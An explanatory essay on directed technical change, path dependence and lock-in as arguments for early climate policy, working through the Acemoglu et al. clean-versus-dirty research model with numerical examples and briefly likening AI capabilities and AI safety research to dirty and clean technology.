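# Directed Technical Change and Path Dependence as a Case for Early Climate Action, and Its Application to AI Safety Research

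## Why the timing of climate policy depends on how technology improves

Directed technical change is innovation whose direction, as well as speed, responds to prices, market size and policy. Economists first used the idea to study wages. Climate economists later used it to ask whether governments should push hard for clean energy now or start gently and tighten policy later. In this literature, a clean technology, such as a solar panel, does a job without emissions, while a dirty technology does the same job by burning fossil fuel.

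The argument for starting climate policy early is that waiting lets fossil fuel technology extend its lead over clean technology. Most researchers work where there is money to make, and most of the money is in the leading technology, which in energy has long been fossil fuel. So fossil fuel technology gets most of the research, and a government that waits ten years faces a wider gap than it would today.

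Economists who take climate change seriously disagree about how quickly to act, and many have recommended starting slowly. Part of the disagreement is ethical, about how much people today should give up for people not yet born. The other part is about whether clean technology gets cheaper by itself or because people work on it.

### Two market failures and two instruments

A factory owner pays for labour and steel, and so has a reason to use them sparingly, but pays nothing for the smoke the factory emits. Jaffe, Newell and Stavins (2004), in *A Tale of Two Market Failures*, use a case like this to explain an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person who causes it. For carbon dioxide, the standard remedy is a carbon tax, a charge on each tonne emitted. Ideally the charge equals the harm done by one more tonne, which economists call the social cost of carbon.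 Estimates of that harm differ a lot. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, put it at $66 for a tonne emitted in 2020 under current policies, while the preferred estimate in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* is $185.

Research has the opposite problem. A firm that develops a better battery bears the whole cost, including failed attempts, but competitors can study the battery and build on it without paying. This unpaid benefit to other firms and researchers is called a knowledge spillover. Buyers gain too, since competition usually keeps the price below what the battery is worth to them. Patents let the inventor keep some of the gain, but according to Jaffe and colleagues it is only a fraction, and sometimes a very small one. The policy for this problem is a research subsidy, which uses public money to raise the private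 return to research in a chosen field.

Clean technology suffers from both failures, which is why Jaffe and colleagues call it "doubly underprovided". One policy cannot easily correct both. A carbon tax brings a battery firm more customers but does not stop rivals from copying its technology, while a subsidy for battery research leaves coal plants as cheap to run as before. Jaffe and colleagues favored using both kinds of policy but considered emissions policy more important, and they warned that technology policy can get expensive when governments use it in place of a carbon price.

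### When technology improves by itself

For a long time, most climate models treated technical change as exogenous. Nordhaus explains in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* that this means basic scientific and technological forces set the rate and direction of progress, and prices, taxes and regulations affect neither. Someone thinking of buying a television is in much the same position, because the set will be cheaper next year whether or not they buy one now.

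The best-known model of this kind is DICE, which the Yale economist William Nordhaus has been revising since about 1990. In DICE, the world divides each period's output among consumption, investment and emission cuts. Emissions warm the planet, and warming reduces later output (by 3.1% at 3°C of warming in the 2023 version). The model finds the path of investment and cuts that gives the highest total welfare over time. It represents clean technology as a "backstop", which stands for whatever mix of solar, wind, nuclear or still unknown technologies could replace all fossil fuel. Barrage and Nordhaus set its price at $515 per tonne of carbon dioxide in 2050. The price falls by 1% a year until then and by 0.1% a year afterwards, whatever governments do.

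Emissions per unit of output also fall on their own, so the cost of cutting emissions to zero drops from 11% of world output in 2020 to 2.7% in 2100. This decline favors leaving much of the reduction for later. Barrage and Nordhaus start from 2020, when existing policy avoided 5% of emissions. In their cost-benefit optimum, that share rises to 39% in 2050 and 84% in 2100, and the carbon price climbs from about $6 a tonne to $115 by 2050.

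Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, had earlier called this pattern the "climate-policy ramp", with modest cuts at first and sharp ones later. His reason was broader than falling costs. Capital earns a good return elsewhere in the economy, so he argued that a society should make its best investments first and cut emissions more deeply as it gets richer. Those investments included research on low-carbon technology, so a slow start on emission cuts did not imply a slow start on research.

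The ramp also depends on discounting, which means counting a future cost or benefit for less than a present one. Suppose a homeowner's roof will need $1,000 of repairs in fifty years. At 5% interest, $87 in the bank today will cover them, but at 1% it takes $608. A higher rate therefore justifies far less spending now to prevent a harm fifty years away, and most climate harm is at least that distant. Barrage and Nordhaus estimate the 2020 social cost of carbon at $32 with a constant 5% discount rate and $485 with a 1% rate.

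The best-known dispute over this timing followed the Stern Review, a 2006 British government report led by the economist Nicholas Stern, which called for deep emissions cuts at once. The Review discounted the welfare of future generations by only 0.1% a year. The discount rate on money is normally higher, because people expect to be richer later, when an extra dollar will matter less to them. Nordhaus replied that the Review's result depended entirely on this assumption about welfare. He calculated that, by the Review's method, the world should pay 15% of its current annual consumption to prevent a loss of 0.01% of output that starts in 2200 and never ends, a conclusion he called absurd.

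Some reasons to act early do not depend on discount rates or technology. Goulder (2020) points out that carbon dioxide concentrations would take centuries to fall even if emissions stopped today, and that species loss is irreversible. Bauer et al. (2024), in *Carbon Dioxide as a Risky Asset*, find that the risk of very high long-term damages is enough to justify strict near-term cuts. Goulder accepts the main point of the exogenous view, that waiting leaves time for cheaper methods to appear. He assumes that this offsets only part of the cost of delay, but gives no figure for how much.

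### When technology responds to incentives

The other view of technology is older than climate economics. In 1932 the British economist John Hicks wrote in *The Theory of Wages* that a change in relative prices spurs inventions that save on whatever has become more expensive. If wages rise, inventors look for ways to use less labour. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) gives an example from energy, drawn from earlier work by Newell, Jaffe and Stavins. Innovation made air conditioners cheaper to buy while energy prices were stable, and more energy-efficient after oil prices rose.

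Hicks's idea proved hard to model. *Localized and Biased Technologies* (Acemoglu, 2014) recounts the attempts of the 1960s. Charles Kennedy and others assumed that a firm can raise the productivity of one input faster only by raising that of another more slowly, and that it chooses the mix that cuts its costs fastest at that moment. They had no good explanation of why a firm that wants profit over many years would do this. Later growth theorists addressed this gap by modelling monopoly profit, which gives an inventor who can charge for a new machine a reason to invent and to prefer one field to another. Daron Acemoglu used this approach to build models of directed technical change in 1998 and 2002.

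*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) describes two forces that determine where research goes in these models. The price effect encourages inventions that are used with scarce inputs, because scarce things fetch high prices. The market size effect encourages inventions that are used with abundant inputs, because those inventions sell more copies. Which effect is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another.

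If the elasticity of substitution between butter and margarine in baking is 3, a 10% rise in the price of butter relative to margarine leads bakers to cut their use of butter relative to margarine by about a quarter, and a smaller share of their spending on the two goes to butter. If the price of paper coffee filters rises by 10% relative to coffee, people buy nearly as many filters as before, and a larger share of their spending on coffee and filters goes to filters. Economists call two inputs substitutes when the elasticity is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

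Whether clean and dirty technologies are complements or substitutes matters because research follows revenue. If two inputs are complements, the one that lags behind becomes scarce and expensive, so its makers earn more and research shifts back to it. If they are substitutes, customers choose the better technology and research shifts towards it too. Electricity from wind and electricity from coal look like substitutes, at least where storage and transmission are good enough. *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, 2022) reports estimates of 2 to 3 for the elasticity of substitution between clean and dirty energy.

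Several economists have added induced technical change (innovation that responds to policy and prices) to climate models and found that it does not by itself establish the case for early action. In *Optimal CO2 Abatement in the Presence of Induced Technological Change*, Goulder and Mathai concluded that when knowledge comes from research, the best plan moves some emission cuts from the present to the future, because research makes later cuts cheaper. The answer was ambiguous when knowledge comes from learning by doing (costs fall as a technology is produced and used), because early cuts then provide the experience that lowers costs. In their simulations, the effect on timing was very weak. In *ENTICE*, David Popp added induced innovation to the DICE climate model and found that omitting it overstates the welfare cost of an optimal carbon tax by 8.3%, but including it barely changes the temperature.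 Goulder reviewed the studies on timing in *Induced Technological Change and Climate Policy* and noted that in all of them some cuts still begin immediately, to get technical change started.

Acemoglu and colleagues got a stronger result by letting scientists in their model choose between clean and dirty technology. Each technology builds on its own past advances, so a year of research on gas turbines leaves clean technology further behind. They grouped earlier advice, all from approaches with exogenous technology, under three labels, and admitted that this was somewhat oversimplified. The Nordhaus answer is limited and gradual intervention, the Stern answer is large, immediate and permanent intervention, and the Greenpeace answer is that growth has to stop. They concluded that governments should intervene immediately and decisively but can later step back, because once clean technology is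 far enough ahead, researchers will choose it for the profit. This conclusion holds only if clean and dirty inputs are close substitutes. With weaker substitutes their model yields the Stern answer, and with complements it yields the Greenpeace answer.

Goulder and Mathai asked when to cut emissions, while Acemoglu and colleagues asked mainly when to redirect research, so their conclusions conflict less than they appear to. A government could consistently do the research early and make many of the cuts later.

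### The premises of the case for early action

The case starts from a fact, that dirty technology is ahead, and adds four claims from which a fifth follows.

1. Research follows profit. Firms and scientists pick the field where a successful invention will earn most. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous give the example of a better component for a fossil fuel power plant, which has a much larger market than a better component for a solar panel. The more of a field's research runs on public grants or curiosity, the less this premise explains.

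2. New results build mainly on earlier results in the same field. An engineer who improves a turbine starts from the best existing turbine and leaves a better one for the next engineer. If solar researchers could use turbine research just as well, a lead in turbines would do them little harm.

3. Clean technology can replace dirty technology. The two have to be substitutes, and fairly close ones, or research would drift back toward the clean side without any help.

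4. Markets undervalue what later researchers gain. In a world that is going to leave fossil fuel behind, a better gas plant delivers most of its benefit soon. Much of the benefit of a better solar panel lies in the still better panels that others will develop from it, and its inventor earns little from those. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous conclude that even a correct carbon tax would leave too little clean research, so that governments need a subsidy as well.

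5. Delay therefore widens the gap that must be closed. While research goes to the dirty side, the ratio of dirty to clean productivity grows. A government that starts later has to support clean research for longer. The economy also grows slowly during the catch-up, because scientists are then improving the less productive technology.

Someone could reject the fourth premise and still accept that delay widens the gap, but they would expect a carbon tax to be enough without a subsidy. Rejecting any of the first three premises weakens the claim that delay widens the gap, because each is part of why the gap grows.

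Some writers have considered applying the same argument to AI safety research. In this analogy, work that makes AI systems more capable takes the place of dirty technology, and work that makes them less likely to cause harm takes the place of clean technology.

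## How past research shapes later research

If new results build mainly on earlier results in the same field, then research is path dependent, meaning that present choices or outcomes depend on past ones even after the original reasons have gone. More than half of the world's railway routes have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, traces this gauge to horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle, where the engineer George Stephenson had worked before he built some of the first modern railways. Engineers have usually preferred a wider gauge, but new lines had to connect with existing ones, so builders nearly always used the same gauge as neighbouring lines.

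### What counts as path dependence

Old technology often survives simply because equipment lasts. A power company may keep an inefficient coal plant because it has already paid for it, and running it costs less than building a new one. Puffert calls this the most trivial form of path dependence, since it ends when the equipment wears out. The railway gauge, by contrast, has outlasted all the original track and wagons, because wheels have to fit rails and railways almost never replace both at once.

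Path dependence requires that a different past could have led to a different present, so persistence alone is not enough. Wheels have been round for thousands of years, but they would have been round whatever had happened earlier. The railway gauge does meet the requirement. Many later lines copied the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, and Stephenson's rivals for the job of building it wanted the rails 5 feet 6 inches apart.

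The economic historian Paul David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, defines a process as path dependent if its own history affects where it ends up in the long run. Mathematicians call such a process non-ergodic. In an ergodic process, the effects of the past eventually disappear. For example, the temperature in a room with a thermostat now depends on whether someone opened a window an hour ago, but by tomorrow the window will make no difference. Page (2005), in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, warns that most evidence that history matters shows only this weaker kind of dependence.

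Page also distinguishes path dependence from increasing returns, where a choice becomes more valuable as more people make it. Increasing returns do not always make history matter. For example, if every buyer prefers the same technology from the start, they will all choose it whatever order they arrive in. History can also matter without increasing returns. A town that builds a school on its only riverside site cannot put a hospital there later, even though building the school first did not make it more valuable.

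### How chance can pick a winner

The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, worked out how increasing returns can produce path dependence, and he published the best-known version of his model in 1989. In his model, buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each makes a permanent choice between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology gets better as more people use it. Nobody owns either technology, and buyers consider only what they would get today.

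Suppose buyers of two technologies, A and B, get a benefit of 10 from the one they prefer and 5 from the other, plus 2 for every earlier buyer of the one they choose. Of the first six buyers, three prefer A and three prefer B. If the three who prefer A come first, they all choose A. The fourth buyer prefers B but would get only 10 from it, compared with 11 from A (5 plus three times 2), and so chooses A too. So do the last two and everyone after them. If the three who prefer B had come first, all six would have chosen B. If the two kinds of buyer had alternated, each technology would have three users and either could still come to dominate.

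With these numbers, a technology that leads by three buyers goes on to take the whole market, and on average one technology gains that lead after nine buyers. A technology that has won only the first buyer has a two-in-three chance of taking the whole market. In Puffert's example, adapted from Arthur's 1989 article, each buyer adds less value, so a technology needs a lead of more than 20. Under constant or diminishing returns, the market tends towards an even split, whatever order the buyers arrive in.

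Once A is ahead by three, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 would make the buyers who prefer B choose it again. If the government waits while ten more people choose A, the subsidy has to exceed 21. Arthur concluded that small subsidies cannot revive a technology that the market has shut out, while large ones may displace the leader.

The case for early climate action uses only part of this model. It requires that fossil fuel's lead now reinforces itself, but not that fossil fuel originally won by luck. Arthur did not expect most ways of generating electricity to behave like A and B. He thought they would eventually run into diminishing returns, as hydropower does when good dam sites run out, and so would share the market. But the climate argument is mainly about increasing returns in research, which can continue even as turbine sites become scarce.

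### The typewriter keyboard

Lock-in is path dependence strong enough that the leading technology stays ahead unless something outside the market intervenes. The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes how Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, spent years rearranging the letters on his typewriter because its metal type bars jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. The arms maker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival designs that could not jam soon appeared, some with more sensible keyboards.

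In the late 1880s, the inventors of touch typing adapted it to Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Typists then learned QWERTY because they expected offices to use it, and offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout. Since typists could not easily change their habits and manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, Remington's main rivals began offering QWERTY too between 1895 and 1905, even though better machines had by then removed the original reason for the layout.

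David wrote that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". His evidence that the system was wrong included 1940s US Navy experiments with the Dvorak keyboard, patented in 1932. In those experiments, a retrained typist's extra speed covered the cost of the retraining within ten days of full-time work.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this evidence in 1990. By Puffert's account, they showed that the experiments were dubious and cited studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6% at most, too little to justify retraining. They did not answer David's explanation of how QWERTY won, which rested on who taught typing and on which machines. Puffert, who had helped David with the research for his article, accepts that switching would cost more than it gained, but still thinks history left typists with a somewhat worse keyboard.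 Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, doubts even that, and describes each keyboard in the QWERTY family as highly efficient for its users' needs. QWERTY is therefore a fairly good illustration of how a lead can reinforce itself, but weak evidence that the result is inefficient.

### Harmless, regrettable and remediable

*Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, by Liebowitz and Margolis, later sorted path dependence into three degrees by the loss it causes. First-degree path dependence causes no loss. For example, a country has to pick one side of the road to drive on, and either will do. Second-degree path dependence causes a loss that nobody could have foreseen, when people choose sensibly based on what they know and later discover that another choice would have been better. Liebowitz and Margolis consider both kinds common and neither a sign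 of market failure. Third-degree path dependence causes a remediable loss, when people know of a better alternative that is worth the full cost of getting it and still do not get it.

Liebowitz and Margolis expected remediable losses to be rare, because someone can usually make money by fixing them. In one of Arthur's examples, technology A gives its first users a payoff of 10 each, rising by 1 with every ten adopters, while B's payoff starts at 4 and rises by 3. Early users choose A, and everyone else follows, though a hundred adopters would get a total of 1,750 from B and only 1,450 from A. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that an owner of B could sell it below cost at first and raise the price later. Arthur had excluded this by assuming that nobody owned either technology.

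The climate argument depends on a loss that can be remedied. That loss comes from the research firms are choosing now, when the harm from emissions is well known. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) note in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* that path dependence combined with unpriced emissions leads an unregulated economy to do too much dirty research. The argument does not require that people were wrong to choose coal in the nineteenth century, since they may have had no better option.

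A far-sighted owner could not easily fix this, because nobody owns clean technology as a whole. Much of the benefit of avoided warming also goes to people who will never buy a solar panel, so no company can charge them for it. David argued that Liebowitz and Margolis had overlooked remedies that only a government can provide. But Liebowitz and Margolis's test still applies to those remedies, so a policy has to cost less than the loss it prevents, even if fossil fuel is shown to lead because of its history.

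### When institutions reinforce the technology

Britain's railways carried coal in small, antiquated wagons that mostly belonged to the mines and other private owners. According to research by Scott that Puffert describes, larger wagons owned by the railways would have cut operating costs by about 56%. But the railways had to carry the old wagons at set rates or compensate their owners, and they would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. The small wagons stayed in use until the government nationalised both the railways and the mines after the Second World War.

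Unruh (2000) made a similar argument about whole industrial economies in *Understanding carbon lock-in*. He argued that fossil fuel technology and the institutions around it developed together and now keep each other in place. He called the combination a techno-institutional complex, and its effect carbon lock-in. Petrol cars, for example, come with filling stations, mechanics, and suburbs designed for driving. Replacing the engine means dealing with all of these, so carbon-saving technology can spread slowly even when it looks like the better buy.

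Clean technologies can get locked in too. In the decade after the Second World War, engineers considered more than ten kinds of nuclear reactor viable. Issues in Science and Technology's *Unlocking Clean Energy* describes how the US Navy chose a water-cooled design for its submarines and then used the same type for an early civilian power plant, which gave the design a head start. In the 1970s, American regulators wrote rules that suited this design and made others very hard to approve. The design came to provide around 90% of the world's nuclear capacity.

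Some carbon lock-in occurs only because energy infrastructure is replaced slowly. *Carbon Lock-In*, by Seto, Davis and colleagues, emphasises the infrastructure's high cost and long life, but a power plant stops contributing to this kind of lock-in when it closes. It is harder to change whatever leads its owner to replace it with another of the same kind. If the cause is mainly regulation or missing power lines, a subsidy for clean research will not remove it. Unruh (2002) argued that escaping lock-in may require forces from outside the system. His account gives a further reason to expect fossil fuel to stay ahead, but it also suggests that research policy alone may not be enough.

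### Counting past research

To test whether past research steers new research, economists need a measure of how much of it a firm or a field can draw on. They usually use a knowledge stock, which counts past patents but gives older ones less weight:

K(t) = new patents in year t + (1 − δ) × K(t−1)

K(t) is the knowledge stock in year t, and δ is the depreciation of knowledge, the yearly rate at which past results lose their usefulness for new research. If δ is 20%, a firm with a stock of 100 that files 10 patents the next year ends up with 10 + 0.8 × 100 = 90, so its stock shrinks even though it has done more research.

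Depreciation does not mean that old results become false. A clever improvement to the carburettor still works, but it is of little use to engineers whose engines have fuel injection. How quickly this happens makes a big difference over a decade or two:

| Depreciation per year | Weight left after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
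| 20% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

If the patent stock depreciates by 20% a year, a short burst of early research is, on this measure, a poor way to prepare for a distant need. A programme that produced 100 patents in a single year and then closed would leave a stock of about 11 ten years later. A programme that produced the same number evenly over ten years would have a stock of about 45 at the end of that period.

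But early research can also lead to more research. Suppose a field's stock of patents depreciates by 20% a year, but each year also leads to new patents equal to 15% of its size. The stock then shrinks by only 5% a year, and after ten years it is at 60% of its original size. If the new patents equal 25% of the stock instead, it grows by 5% a year and is 63% larger after ten years.

In a field that replaces less knowledge than it loses, a head start can last a long time but eventually disappears. If a government pays for 10 extra patents every year, the stock of patents approaches 200 whether it began at 20 or at 1,000. A head start is permanent in a field that more than replaces what it loses. So early research matters decades later only if someone keeps renewing it or if it leads to enough further research.

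Knowledge of dirty technology depreciates too, which weakens the case against waiting. Suppose the stock of dirty knowledge is ten times the clean stock and both lose 20% a year. If dirty research stopped and clean research did just enough to keep its stock constant, the two stocks would be equal after a little more than ten years. But turbines do not get worse when engineers stop improving them, so the dirty technology would still perform better at that point.

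## The model of clean and dirty research

The 2012 model of Acemoglu and colleagues tracks the productivity of machines instead of a knowledge stock. Productivity never declines, so a neglected technology falls behind only because the other one improves. The model is small enough to work through by hand.

### The economy in the model

Each period, the economy makes a single final good, Y, from a clean input, Y_c, and a dirty input, Y_d. For electricity, Y_c could be power from wind and Y_d power from coal. The two combine like this:

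Y = (Y_c^((ε−1)/ε) + Y_d^((ε−1)/ε))^(ε/(ε−1))

The symbol ε (epsilon) is the elasticity of substitution. When ε is very high, the formula comes close to plain addition, so either input can fully replace the other. Whenever ε is above 1, the economy can produce some output without any dirty input.

Firms make each input with workers and with machines designed for it, such as wind turbines or coal boilers. If all the machines in a sector are equally good, its output is:

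Y_j = (A_j × L_j)^(1−α) × x_j^α

Here j is either c or d, L_j is the number of workers in the sector, x_j is the number of machines, and A_j is their productivity. Firms spend a share α of their revenue on machines (one third in the paper's simulations) and the rest on wages. The total workforce is fixed, and workers move freely between the sectors. Each type of machine has a single supplier, which charges a monopoly price of 1/α times its cost, or three times cost in the simulations.

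The number of scientists is fixed too. At the start of each period, every scientist chooses the clean or the dirty sector and then works on one randomly chosen machine there. The work succeeds with probability η_j (eta), and a success multiplies the machine's quality by 1 + γ (gamma). A successful scientist gets a patent that lasts one period and earns the monopoly profit on the machine. If s_j(t) is the share of scientists who choose sector j in period t, average productivity changes as follows:

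A_j(t) = (1 + γ η_j s_j(t)) × A_j(t−1)

In the simulations, γ is 1 and η_j is 2% a year in both sectors, so a sector improves by 2% a year if it has all the scientists and not at all if it has none. Because research multiplies the existing level of technology, a 2% improvement adds more to an excellent boiler than to a poor wind turbine. The model thus has research build on earlier research in the same sector, without improving technology in the other.

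The last equation describes the environment:

S(t+1) = (1 + δ) × S(t) − ξ × Y_d(t)

S is the quality of the environment, ranging from zero to an unpolluted maximum. Each unit of dirty input lowers S by ξ (xi), and nature restores a share δ (delta) of the current quality each period. If the maximum is 100 and δ is 1%, nature can restore at most 1 unit per period. Once fossil fuel does more damage than that, quality falls, and the fall accelerates because the amount restored shrinks as quality does.

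If S reaches zero, it stays there. Acemoglu and colleagues call this an environmental disaster and set it at 6°C of warming in their simulations. They treat it as infinitely bad, so no discount rate, however high, can make it worth accepting.

### What research pays in each sector

Scientists go where they expect the higher profit. The firms that make an input spend a share α of their revenue on machines, and the machines' suppliers keep a share 1 − α of that as profit. Research profit therefore rises and falls with the revenue of the sector. Writing p_j for the price of input j, the expected profit from research in sector j is:

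Π_j = η_j × (1 + γ) × α(1 − α) × p_j^(1/(1−α)) × L_j × A_j(t−1)

Dividing the dirty version by the clean one removes the terms they share:

Π_d/Π_c = (η_d/η_c) × (p_d/p_c)^(1/(1−α)) × (L_d/L_c) × (A_d(t−1)/A_c(t−1))

If this ratio is above 1, dirty research is more profitable. The term η_d/η_c compares the chances of success in the two sectors and equals 1 if research is equally hard in both. Each of the other terms is one of the forces that direct research.

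The price term is the price effect and the worker term is the market size effect, both from Acemoglu's earlier models. The price effect favours the backward sector, because energy made with worse machines is more expensive. The market size effect favours the sector with more workers, because they make a larger market for machines. The past productivity term is the direct productivity effect, which favours the advanced sector because a successful scientist there improves a machine that is already good.

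All three depend on the technology gap, G = A_d/A_c. Competition makes the dirty input cheaper in proportion to G^(1−α), so the price effect works out at 1/G. The direct productivity effect is G, and the two cancel. (They cancel exactly only if one ignores the improvements that scientists make during the current period, which are small.) What remains is the market size effect:

Π_d/Π_c ≈ G^((1−α)(ε−1))

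When ε is above 1, the exponent is positive, so a lead in technology makes research more profitable in the leading sector. The exponent is negative when ε is below 1, which makes research more profitable in the lagging sector.

For example, suppose that α is one third, ε is 4, and dirty machines are twice as productive as clean ones. The dirty input is then 37% cheaper. Customers buy more than six times as much of it and spend four times as much on it, so the dirty sector employs four times as many workers. The price effect favours clean research by a factor of 2, and the direct productivity effect favours dirty research by the same factor, so the two cancel. The market size effect favours dirty research by a factor of 4, which makes dirty research four times as profitable overall.

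If ε were 0.5 instead, the dirty input would still be 37% cheaper, but customers would buy only a little more of it and would spend less on it than on the clean input. Clean research would then pay about 26% better than dirty research, even though clean machines were half as good.

### What happens without policy

Acemoglu and colleagues assume that ε is above 1 and that clean technology starts far enough behind for dirty research to pay better. Every scientist then chooses the dirty sector, and clean machines don't improve. In the example with ε at 4, the gap grows by 2% a year, so after 35 years it has doubled from 2 to 4, and dirty research pays 16 times as well as clean research.

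Dirty production also grows without limit, and in the long run it grows as fast as dirty productivity. The environment can repair only a limited amount of harm per period, so the economy always ends in disaster.

With close substitutes, disaster comes sooner when research responds to profit. If scientists were instead divided at random, so that both technologies improved at the same speed, dirty production would grow by 1% a year in the long run instead of 2%. But a subsidy could not redirect scientists in that economy, so averting disaster would take a carbon tax that kept rising forever.

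Disaster is certain only if fossil fuel never runs short. Acemoglu and colleagues also solve a version in which the dirty input needs a resource that gets more expensive to extract as it runs out. The rising cost shrinks the market for dirty machines, and if ε is above 1, research eventually moves to the clean sector without any policy. The economy can then escape disaster if the environment starts in good enough condition. They consider the basic version more relevant to coal, which is unlikely to run short for a long time.

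Dechezleprêtre and Hémous describe a 2016 model by Acemoglu, Akcigit, Hanley and Kerr that includes a depleting resource and uses data on energy firms. In that model too, research switches to clean technology by itself, but too late to avoid large climate damage. So the prediction of certain disaster depends on the model's assumptions, but the weaker claim that the market switches too late holds in both models.

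### How a temporary subsidy changes the direction

Suppose the government adds a subsidy q to each dollar of profit from clean research, so that a scientist who would have earned $1 gets 1 + q dollars. In the example, dirty research pays four times as well, so 1 + q has to be a little more than 4 to attract scientists to clean research. If each period is one year and we allow for the current year's improvements, the exact subsidy needed is 308%.

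This subsidy is large, but it can fall over time. Once the scientists have moved, clean productivity grows by 2% a year and dirty productivity stays constant. After 15 years, dirty machines are only about 1.5 times as productive as clean ones, and a subsidy of 125% is enough. After 36 years, clean machines are slightly better than dirty ones, and the government can end the subsidy. Clean research is then more profitable because clean technology is ahead, and the same forces that used to keep scientists in the dirty sector keep them in the clean one. A wider initial gap would require a larger subsidy for longer.

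When the clean and dirty technologies are nearly equal, scientists may all choose clean research because they expect everyone else to, or all choose dirty research for the same reason. This can happen if ε is above 2.5 (with α at one third), because each scientist who moves to the clean sector then makes clean research more attractive to the others, as better clean machines enlarge the clean market. With ε at 10 and the five-year periods of the simulations, it can happen whenever the two technologies are within about 8% of each other.

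Acemoglu and colleagues avoid the problem by making the subsidy large enough to rule out the all-dirty outcome. *A Comment on Innovation in the Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Wiskich, 2019) found that other ways of allocating innovation in the model can produce substantially different results when ε is high.

### Strong substitutes, weak substitutes and complements

Moving the scientists does not guarantee lower emissions. Better clean machines draw workers and customers away from the dirty sector, but they also make the whole economy richer, and a richer economy can afford more of everything, including machines for burning coal. Which of these wins depends on ε. Once clean technology is far ahead and dirty technology has stopped improving, dirty production changes in proportion to:

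A_c^(1 − (1−α)ε)

The exponent is zero when ε equals 1/(1 − α), which is 1.5 if α is one third. Acemoglu and colleagues call the inputs strong substitutes if ε is at least that high and weak substitutes if it lies between 1 and that value. The formula gives these results:

| ε | Kind of substitutes | Change in dirty production each time clean productivity doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Weak | +15% |
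| 1.5 | Strong (just) | 0% |
| 3 | Strong | −50% |
| 4 | Strong | −69% |
| 10 | Strong | −98% |

If clean and dirty goods are strong substitutes, a temporary subsidy for clean research can prevent environmental disaster without stopping growth, provided the environment can withstand the fossil fuel burned while clean technology catches up. If they are weak substitutes, the subsidy still moves all scientists to clean research permanently, but disaster occurs because dirty production keeps growing even though nobody improves dirty machines. Only permanent regulation, such as a carbon tax, can prevent disaster in that case.

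The result is bleakest when the clean and dirty inputs are complements, with ε below 1. Scientists work on clean technology first because it is behind, and once it has caught up they divide their effort between the two sectors. A subsidy cannot change that division in the long run. But the economy needs more of both inputs to grow, so growth always means more fossil fuel, and disaster is avoidable only if growth stops.

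Estimates of the elasticity between clean and dirty energy range from 2 to 3, above the threshold of 1.5. But the threshold depends on how the model treats emissions. In Dechezleprêtre and Hémous's version, emissions come from running certain dirty machines, and better clean technology reduces pollution only if ε is above 1 + 1/(1 − α), or 2.5, which is within the range of the estimates. The subsidy can be temporary because clean technology replaces dirty technology. In a variant where research only reduces the pollution from existing machines, the subsidy has to be permanent.

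### Why the best policy uses both a tax and a subsidy

A government could also move scientists with a carbon tax, because a tax on the dirty input shrinks the market for dirty machines. If τ (tau) is the tax as a share of the dirty input's price, the profit ratio becomes:

Π_d/Π_c ≈ G^((1−α)(ε−1)) / ((1 + q) × (1 + τ)^ε)

With ε at 4 and a gap of 2, several combinations are just enough to send all the scientists to the clean sector:

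| Carbon tax | Clean research subsidy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 308% |
| 20% | 97% |
| 42% | 0% |

Suppose the harm from emissions justifies a 20% tax on dirty energy. Raising the tax to 42% would get some scientists to switch to clean research, but everyone who uses dirty energy would have to pay it while clean machines are only half as good. People would cut back on energy that is worth more to them than its full cost, harm included. Keeping the tax at 20% and adding a 97% subsidy for clean research would move the scientists without that loss. A 308% subsidy with no tax would also move them, but it would leave coal power too cheap in the meantime.

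Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the best policy in their model combines a carbon tax, a subsidy for clean research, and a subsidy for the use of all machines, clean and dirty, to offset the suppliers' monopoly prices. The carbon tax equals the value of the harm that one more unit of dirty input does in all later periods. The research subsidy is needed because scientists with one-period patents choose between clean and dirty research by comparing this period's profits, while society gains from an improvement for as long as people use the machine or its successors. If the discount rate is low enough, meaning that people are willing to wait for benefits, the best research subsidy is temporary whenever ε is above 1. The carbon tax is temporary only if the clean and dirty inputs are strong substitutes.

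Acemoglu and colleagues measured the value of the research subsidy by simulating the best policy with and without it. With ε at 10 and a discount rate of 1.5% a year, the initial carbon tax had to be 40 times higher without the subsidy. This is partly because the tax in the combined policy is very low. Clean inputs reach 90% of input production within 30 years under that policy, so there are soon few dirty inputs left to tax.

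When ε is high, the clean sector catches up quickly because it starts only slightly behind. The simulations set the starting productivities to match world production of fossil and non-fossil energy from 2002 to 2006. If the world uses six times as much dirty energy as clean, dirty machines must be about 2.4 times as productive when ε is 3. When ε is 10, they need to be only 1.3 times as productive, because customers who see hardly any difference between the inputs will switch for a small saving.

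The multiple of 40 is therefore a poor guide to how high a real carbon price would have to be. The welfare loss is easier to interpret. In the same simulation, relying on the tax alone was as bad as losing 1.66% of consumption in every period. Across the paper's four combinations of elasticity and discount rate, the loss ranged from 1.02% to 3.15% and was larger when the elasticity, ε, was 3.

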